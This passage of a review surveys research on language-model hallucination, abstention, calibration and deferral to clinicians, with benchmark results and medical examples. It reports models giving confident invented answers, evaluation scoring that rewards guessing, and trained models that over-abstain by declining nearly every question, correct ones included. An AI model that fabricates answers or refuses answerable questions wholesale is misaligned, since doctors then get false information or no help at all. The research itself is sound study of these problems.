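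Semantic entropy performed close to chance on this task, with average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model, probably because a model can give the same unsupported answer, or the same refusal, every time. HaMI, a detector that reads a model's full activations, did almost as well as the circuit-based network (average AUC 0.84 compared with 0.86), so the circuit is more valuable as an explanation than as a detector.

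The circuit-based network also improved decisions on two new sets of questions and in two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. A doctor's question about a drug dose usually has an answer, so this circuit may not explain why a model gets such a question wrong.

### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

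To test this, Kumaran and colleagues first asked each of four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

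However, the model used this information inefficiently. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, because over 1,000 questions it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.90, picking the same number of answers by token probability would give an accuracy of about 94%. A hospital that can see the token probabilities may therefore do better by setting its own threshold than by letting the model decide when to answer.

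Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered other questions. The changes were at most 6% of the size of the normal activations. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

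This shows that the added direction controls abstention, but it does not conclusively show that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the option to abstain, so the direction may partly represent a simple preference for or against that option. Their statistical analysis attributes about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift with the same two probabilities.

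Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. They conclude that the models' activations hold more information about confidence than either measure shows.

Abstention also depended on the model and the instructions. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. In another test, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it always abstain at a threshold of 100%. A hospital could therefore keep the same model but lose most of the abstentions it relied on by rewriting one sentence of its instructions.

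## Why do language models guess, and can they be made to abstain?

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered anyway, giving three different wrong dates in three attempts. Semantic entropy detects this kind of disagreement between answers.

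Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that learning to predict text produces some false statements even if the training data contain no errors. The usual tests then reward models that keep guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, is a revised version of their argument.

### Facts that appear only once

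Suppose a model learns from 1,000 correct statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention the person it was about. A new question from the same source is much like the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will be about people who aren't in the data. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, and the method of estimating it from single appearances goes back to Alan Turing.

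The model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model names a date as often as its training data do, about 20% of its answers will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more exact version. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). With only 1,000 examples, the third term is larger than 2, so the bound is useless. With 100 million examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least about 18%. A method that meets the same conditions can keep the error rate to about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

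The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1 in E and how often those answers occur in the training data. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training data answer 90% of questions, its δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Next-token training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could lower its loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all those answers together. The bound therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining, its initial training on text, but not to every finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

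The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, that each has one correct answer with one wording, and that later questions come from the same source as the training data. A side effect that appears in a single case report is arbitrary, like a birthday, if nothing else about the drug predicts it. If other drugs of the same chemical class have the same effect, the model may be able to infer the side effect, and the theorem doesn't apply.

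A more general result, which covers other kinds of error, is that generating valid text is at least as hard, in one sense, as recognising it. A language model can be used to judge whether a statement is valid by checking whether it gives the statement a high enough probability. Suppose this test misclassifies 10% of a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If possible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small, at least about 20% of the statements the model generates will be errors.

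Some errors occur because the model represents the problem badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word in pieces such as "EEP", not letter by letter, and a related model that spelled out the word first counted correctly. Models have also often invented references to books and articles. Single appearances in the training data don't explain this well, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, and it would mean that repeating a fact in the training data isn't enough to prevent errors about it.

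### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. But if a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing can't lower the model's expected score, however unsure it is.

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used by prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented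 answer.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini about six more right answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones.

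OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty will not solve hallucination while the main benchmarks reward lucky guesses. Its review of those benchmarks supports the claim that they favour guessing, but doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from its developers' attention to benchmark scores.

### Putting the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" earns 0, then an answer with a probability p of being right earns on average

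p − L × (1 − p).

This expected score is above zero only if p > L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, answering raises the average score only when confidence is above 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Giving 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

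This is Chow's rule, and some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, because how cautious it should be depends on it. They also want these stated penalties in the tests that developers already compete on. A single model could then do well at every penalty by guessing freely when there is no penalty for errors and abstaining more when the penalty is high.

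The paper's main experiment tests which kind of scoring would favour a simple check for hallucinations. In this check, a model answers a SimpleQA question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table shows the effect per 100 questions when the question states no scoring rule. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

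| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones from GPT-5, and 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones from Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With a penalty of just over half a point per error, the check would improve all four models' scores, even if the models weren't told about the penalty.

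When the questions stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, however, the researchers changed the check so that when a model's two answers disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. The small gain in accuracy there came from the second attempt, not from abstaining.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. The experiment did not train any model with the new scoring. It shows that stated penalties would reward a more cautious system, but not that they would make a model more cautious.

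### Do models follow a stated rule?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller open models follow rules to abstain below a confidence threshold. The main test used 12 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from four model families and three stages of training. Each question stated the credit for abstaining and told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below the threshold.

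With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 50% to 90%, did not increase abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

Some decisions were incompatible with a fixed estimate of confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50%, because it is less than 50% sure, should also decline it at 90%. Decisions were inconsistent in this way for 13.5% of questions on average, and for 40% with one version. Moon notes that stating a threshold might change the model's confidence, or that some decisions might be noise.

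A model might understand the rule but have no good estimate of its own confidence. To check this, Moon showed each model an answer it had given, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet even with the extra line in place, they abstained on their own answers only about three points more often at a threshold of 90% than at 50%. Evidently, a model that can use a probability supplied by someone else won't necessarily apply the rule to its own answers.

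The extra line also made models decline many questions they could have answered correctly. At a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When it was told to answer every question, it got about 155 of those 483 right (32%).

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in one setting. Moon used questions with known answers to correct the model's P(True) scores, which are its ratings of its own answers, and gave an answer only if its corrected score exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right, while the model with the extra line answered 7% and got 82% of those right. With a penalty of 1 for errors, Moon's method earned 0.13 more points per question. But when Moon fitted the correction on one collection of trivia and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold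 of 75% than abstaining on every question.

The incentive argument concerns how developers train and choose models, and Moon's main test used models that had not been trained on this scoring, so these results don't refute it. They do show that frequent abstention is not evidence that a model follows the stated rule. Moon also tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

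There are other reasons to doubt that scoring fully explains why models guess. Pretraining produces errors before any test is run, and an incentive to abstain does little for a model that can't detect which of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains only when the prompt states the penalty might still guess in ordinary use.

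### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA questions all have answers, but people also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and others ask about matters that are unknown, subjective or too recent for the model's training data. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

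The main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstained on questions that called for abstention. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even without the words "I don't know". A small language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference on average among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining, and they tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since their training.

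Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often reward them for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the ordinary models their developers started from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. The models often invented details missing from the question, or gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their intermediate steps. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

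The incentive argument would predict this, because training that rewards verified right answers gives no reward for noticing that a question has no answer. Results for Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, also fit the argument, since the stage that rewarded verifiable answers lowered abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues put more emphasis on an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. They found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, but they doubt that it repairs this inability. Their comparisons can't separate this explanation from the incentive one, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

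### Diseases and festivals that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 62,411 invented terms and names. A program recombines parts of real ones, producing medical terms such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and events such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". It then discards any that occur in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. The researchers ask the models whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began and where it is found. The hallucination rate is the share of all replies in which the model doesn't abstain.

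The wording of the question had a large effect. Six widely used open models failed to abstain on an average of 16.2% of questions about whether something existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. In tests on a smaller set of terms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 2.8% of questions about existence but 35.0% of questions about meaning. Asking what a term means presupposes that it is real, and the model often accepted this even though it could usually recognise an invented term when asked directly. A doctor who misremembers a syndrome's name is more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists.

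Differences between models were just as large. The average rate was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger versions did not always do better. On questions about the meaning of terms, the rate for Llama rose from 26.4% with 8 billion parameters to 50.9% with 70 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, had a rate of 47.2% on medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model. But BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model, at 76.0% compared with 66.8%.

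Reasoning models had high rates here as well, although more reasoning did not always make them worse. The open model GPT-OSS 20B explained 54.8% of invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41.0% at its medium one. These figures exclude replies that ran past the length limit, which became more common with more reasoning. That exclusion may explain part of the improvement.

Models with low hallucination rates abstained most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 17% contained false claims about related subjects.

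The scoring is strict because it counts any explanation of an invented term as a hallucination. One of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to the drug. Some of the counted hallucinations may be sensible interpretations like this one. The researchers acknowledge that a phrase missing from their collection may still be in use somewhere. They also observe that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly when the search finds nothing, though this helps less with rare terms that return a few results.

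### What a hallucination rate leaves out

For current models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the broadest comparison. This test of factual knowledge covers health, law, business, software, science and the humanities. It defines the hallucination rate differently from PhantomBench, as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and none for declining.

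Three invented models show how far these measures can diverge, assuming that none gives partial answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 27 | 3 | 90% | 43 | 28% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 45 | 9% |
| C | 10 | 3 | 87 | 3% | 7 | 23% |

Model A is the most accurate and has by far the highest hallucination rate. Model C has the lowest hallucination rate, but it declines almost every question, and nearly a quarter of the answers it does give are wrong. A doctor deciding how far to trust an answer needs the figure in the last column, which neither the accuracy nor the hallucination rate provides.

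In a copy of the page from 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

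In the published figures, Fable 5.1 had 68 right answers per 100 questions and a net score of 46, so it gave about 22 wrong answers, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If each wrong answer lost a model 3 points instead of 1, Carbon's score would fall from 54 to about 45, and Fable's from 46 to about 2. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how much harm an error does.

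When Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones to find a trend. Still, rates of 4% and 11% show that a strong model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The test doesn't measure whether such a model is equally careful when a question lacks a necessary detail.

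### Training a model to decline

The most direct way to train a model to abstain is to give it examples of abstention. Developers ask the model questions with known answers and estimate how likely it is to get each one right. If the model is likely to be right, they use the known answer as the training target. Otherwise, they replace it with "I don't know". Developers must test the same model they plan to train, because models may differ in which questions they can answer.

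Moon tried a version of this on OLMo 3 7B with 2,276 trivia questions, stating a threshold of 50% or 90% and using the model's corrected P(True) to decide when it should answer. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75%, a threshold it had not seen in training, it answered 1%. It declined about 94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated confidence above 75%. Because it declined nearly everything, it avoided a negative score but scored almost the same as a program that always abstains.

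The training examples may have been part of the problem. Only 3.3% of the questions at the 90% threshold had an answer as their target, so the model learned to decline when the threshold was high. Training with four thresholds made its behaviour more orderly, with the share of questions it answered falling from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It also scored above zero at thresholds of 40% and 60%, which were not used in training. But this was a single training run that also used more examples, and the model still gained nothing at 75%.

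The trained model had apparently learned which questions are generally hard, since it selected questions no better than a model trained on labels derived from a different model's knowledge. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, labels derived from the model's own knowledge worked better, and training raised the average score at a 75% threshold from −0.05 to +0.09 points per question. Whether examples teach a model about its own gaps seems to depend on the model.

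Reinforcement learning can use the penalties directly, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. Moon cites work in which models trained for one fixed penalty did well when that penalty was high, but also reports that a model can learn to abstain on everything. This may be because abstaining on everything is a quick way to improve the score. If a model is right 40% of the time and the penalty is 3, always answering scores 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 points on average, while never answering scores 0. Once the model stops answering, it gets no further evidence about which answers would have earned points.

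Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately, so that people can apply a threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence that the model states. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, or 0.2 on average. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, which is the most that any stated confidence can earn for that answer. In general, an answer with a probability p of being right earns at most p², so the model does best to choose its most probable answer and state its true confidence. Without the squared term, it would earn the same average reward whatever confidence it stated.

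The main difficulty is teaching a model to vary its confidence correctly from question to question. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its estimated probability of being right, using examples rather than this reward. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. This made them less overconfident, but they would decline nearly every question at a 75% threshold. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B used 14 different confidence levels and had a small positive score at that threshold.

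Even after a model has learned to abstain, whether it does so can depend on the wording of a request. Moon placed the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question. At a threshold of 75%, the OLMo model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions without that sentence and more than 93% with it. A doctor who only wanted a shorter reply would therefore have unintentionally stopped the model from abstaining on most questions. Training with four thresholds did not prevent this.

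## What should a decision-support system do once it has found a gap?

A system that only reports "I don't know" doesn't help the doctor decide. What it should do next depends on what is missing. If it lacks a fact about the patient, such as their weight, it can ask, since the medical literature won't contain it. If it lacks knowledge that somebody has already written down, such as a drug's side effects, it can look it up. If neither would fill the gap in time, it can hand the case to a person. The wrong choice wastes effort and can cause errors.

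### When is a question worth asking?

Every question takes time, and some, such as a blood test, also take money. MYCIN's long typed consultations were one reason it never went into routine use. The value of information is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the average expected loss of the best action once the answer is known. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend this reduction in loss as a measure of uncertainty, and here it is applied to one question about one patient. The question is worth asking if the reduction exceeds the time and money it takes, measured on the same scale.

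With the losses used earlier for the pneumonia ward (20 for a death at home and 1 for a needless admission), admission is the better choice above a risk of about 5%. Suppose that the urea of two patients is unknown, and that each has a one in five chance of a high result:

| | Mr Brown | Mrs Green |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death before the test | 4% | 30% |
| Risk if urea is high | 12% | 50% |
| Risk if urea is normal | 2% | 25% |
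| Expected loss without the test | 0.80 (send home) | 0.70 (admit) |
| Expected loss with the test | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Value of the test | 0.30 | 0 |

The doctor would admit Mr Brown if the result were high, with an expected loss of 0.88, and send him home if it were normal, with an expected loss of 0.40. Weighted by the probability of each result, these losses average about 0.50. Either result would change Mrs Green's estimated risk more than Mr Brown's, but the doctor would admit her anyway, so the test has no value for this decision. For Mr Brown, the test is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.30 to the expected loss. If the laboratory is slow at night and the delay has an expected loss of 0.40, the doctor should decide without the test.

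The calculation needs an estimate of how likely each result is, and estimates based on hospital records can be biased. If doctors order urea tests mainly for patients who look ill, a model trained on the recorded results will overestimate how often patients who look well have high urea. The system can calculate a value only for questions that its model contains. A program built on CURB-65 can calculate the value of a urea test but not the value of asking about cancer, which CURB-65 leaves out. TEIRESIAS could ask its expert for a missing rule only after he had rejected a diagnosis.

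### Language models and robots that ask

A language model doesn't need a fixed list of questions, because it can ask about anything it can put into words, but it may still ask badly. In 2024, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested how well models ask questions using MediQ, the set of medical questions on which models in the abstention tests almost never declined to answer. One model received only part of a patient's record and could question a second model that held the rest. Just telling models to ask questions made their answers less accurate. They did better when they first estimated whether they knew enough and asked only if they did not, though still worse than models that had the whole record from the start. The simulated patient was easier to question than a real one, who may misunderstand or forget.

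KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, decides when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability, and a threshold set by conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if several remain.

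Under this rule, the answer to the question determines which action the robot takes. But the threshold depends only on probabilities, so it is the same whether a wrong choice would ruin the microwave or merely bring someone the wrong cup. A value-of-information calculation would account for that difference, but it would need an estimate of the damage, which KnowNo doesn't require.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

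Many chatbots can search for knowledge they lack, which helps if the answer can be found. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when it can't in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them with no answer as worded, and matched the two halves for length and subject. Some of the unanswerable questions concern the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others omit a detail, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the American state.

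Nine language models answered the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable ones, the published average rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, but the harm was usually small. More than half of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

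Searching also cost more. Xie and colleagues measured cost with

tokens per correct response = Σ (g + 0.25·x + 500·n) / (number of correct responses),

where g is the number of tokens a model generates for a question, x is the number it reads, and n is the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The average cost doubled from 382 to 765. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times per question, most of the gain in accuracy came with the first search. Accuracy levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept getting worse and the cost kept rising.

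The problem is clearest on questions with a missing detail, where models abstained only 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. On comparable questions that included the detail, models with search were right 80.6% of the time. The remedy for the Georgia question was to ask the user which Georgia they meant, and a model that searches instead will find plenty of pages about both.

Models also abstained more often when the retrieved text indicated that there was no answer. But people rarely publish pages to say that something is unknown, so a search will often return text that is merely on the same topic. Xie and colleagues tried changing both the questions and the retrieval, which reduced the problem but did not solve it. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgements 84% of the time, so small differences between models are uncertain.

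### Does the evidence support the answer?

After a search, the system has to judge whether the text it found settles the question. A simple method is to ask a second model whether the evidence is sufficient. But even if that model is right, the model writing the answer may ignore the evidence and answer from memory. For example, if someone asks who runs P&G and the retrieved pages discuss only its products, a language model may still name a chief executive it learned about in training, who may have left since.

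Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, test for this by changing the names. Their program replaces every person, organisation, place and date in the question and the evidence with an invented one, keeping the relations between them. It does this three times with different substitutes. The model answers each version, and the program translates the answers back:

score = (number of translated answers that match the original answer) / 3.

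The system gives its answer if the score is at least 0.6, which means at least two matches out of three. If the evidence names the chief executive, the answer should change when invented names replace the real ones, and it should match the original answer once the real names are restored. If the model relied on memory instead, the answers will probably not match, because it has learned nothing about an invented company.

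The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.1. MIRAGE contains questions that the model was meant to answer. In FaithEval, the evidence is missing or misleading, so the model should always abstain.

| Method | MIRAGE: abstained | MIRAGE: answered correctly | FaithEval: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.6% | 91.3% | 5.1% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 1.8% | 92.5% | 16.4% |
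| Check for sufficient evidence | 49.6% | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Changing the names | 0.5% | 93.0% | 70.1% |

The sufficiency check and the changed names stopped about the same share of unsupported answers, but the sufficiency check also blocked half of the answers on MIRAGE. Agreement between repeated answers missed most of the unsupported ones, probably because the model gave the same memorized answer each time. The changed names had a smaller advantage on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, where another method was slightly more accurate (66.9% versus 65.5%).

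Even the better methods let through about three in ten unsupported answers on FaithEval. Changing names is also less suited to medicine than to company news. A doctor treating a patient with a penicillin allergy would want the model to use its knowledge that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but it couldn't do so if a program had replaced "amoxicillin" with an invented word. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method fits questions built around named things. The method also doesn't give a reason for a mismatch, so the system would still have to work out whether to search again, ask the user or pass the case on.

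### Who is likelier to be right?

Some gaps remain after every affordable question and search. In the earlier example of deferral, the specialist was always right, but real specialists make mistakes. The machine should therefore keep a case if

P(machine is right on this case) ≥ P(person is right on this case) − c,

where c is the cost of the person's time, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose c is zero and the machine is 70% confident, with good calibration. It should defer to a doctor who is right on 80% of such cases, but not to one who is right on 60%. A fixed threshold of 90% would send the case to either doctor. Methods that estimate both probabilities from data, or learn directly when to hand over, are called learning to defer.

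The gain from deferral comes from differences between the person and the machine. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of one kind of X-ray and 60% of another, while a machine is right on 70% of the first and 80% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, each alone is right 75% of the time, but together they are right 85% of the time if the doctor takes the first kind and the machine takes the second. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports such a difference in judging liver scarring, with radiologists better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model better at early scarring. If a doctor and a machine do well and badly on the same cases, no deferral rule can help much.

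When staff are short, the machine's uncertainty is also a poor guide to which cases a doctor should review first. If the machine's confidence in a case is 55% and a doctor would be right 58% of the time, her review adds little. She would help more with a case where the machine's confidence is 75% but she would be right 95% of the time.

The weak point is the estimate of the person's accuracy. It requires many past cases with both the doctor's decision and the truth on record, and it may not apply to a new colleague. It can also have its own gaps. The asthma records, for example, can't show whose judgement about sending asthmatics home was better.

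### Two simulations with stored mammograms

Breast screening is a good setting for testing deferral because the images are standard and later biopsies show who had cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and may ask for a third opinion if they disagree.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC, an early system of this kind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic network unchanged and uses only its confidence score. From past cases, it estimates how often the network and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians wherever they did better. A setting determines how heavily missed cancers count relative to false alarms. Only 243 of the 12,169 cases used to fit this rule were cancers, so many cut-offs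 would have fitted the data equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't decide where the cut-offs fall.

The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading had found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the other women. With one setting, CoDoC found 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, and with another it found 71.0% and cleared 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms at the same rate of detection, though the rise from 96.1% to 96.9% cleared amounts to about 20% fewer. They also report a 66% reduction in clinicians' workload.

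The researchers also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays with five commercial programs for detecting tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms for three of them. The researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results for the other two. Because CoDoC receives only that score, it treats all patients with the same score alike, even if the clinic's radiologists are much better at diagnosing some of them.

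A later Dutch study used a separate estimate of uncertainty. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 exams of 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening, and another 34 had appeared between screenings. The team chose thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

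For each exam, a network gave a probability of cancer and an uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its average prediction for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty was low, its prediction alone determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The network handled 38% of exams alone. The combined system would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under double reading of every exam.

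The uncertainty estimate separated reliable from unreliable predictions. The network's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest. On its own, the network would have missed an invasive cancer in a 63-year-old woman, but its high uncertainty would have sent her images to radiologists. The combined system would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman, because the network was wrongly certain. One of the two radiologists had also judged her mammogram normal.

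A single extra miss is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small loss. *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, in The ASCO Post, gives a confidence interval of 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000 for the detection rate. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the exact numbers probably won't carry over to other countries, such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam.

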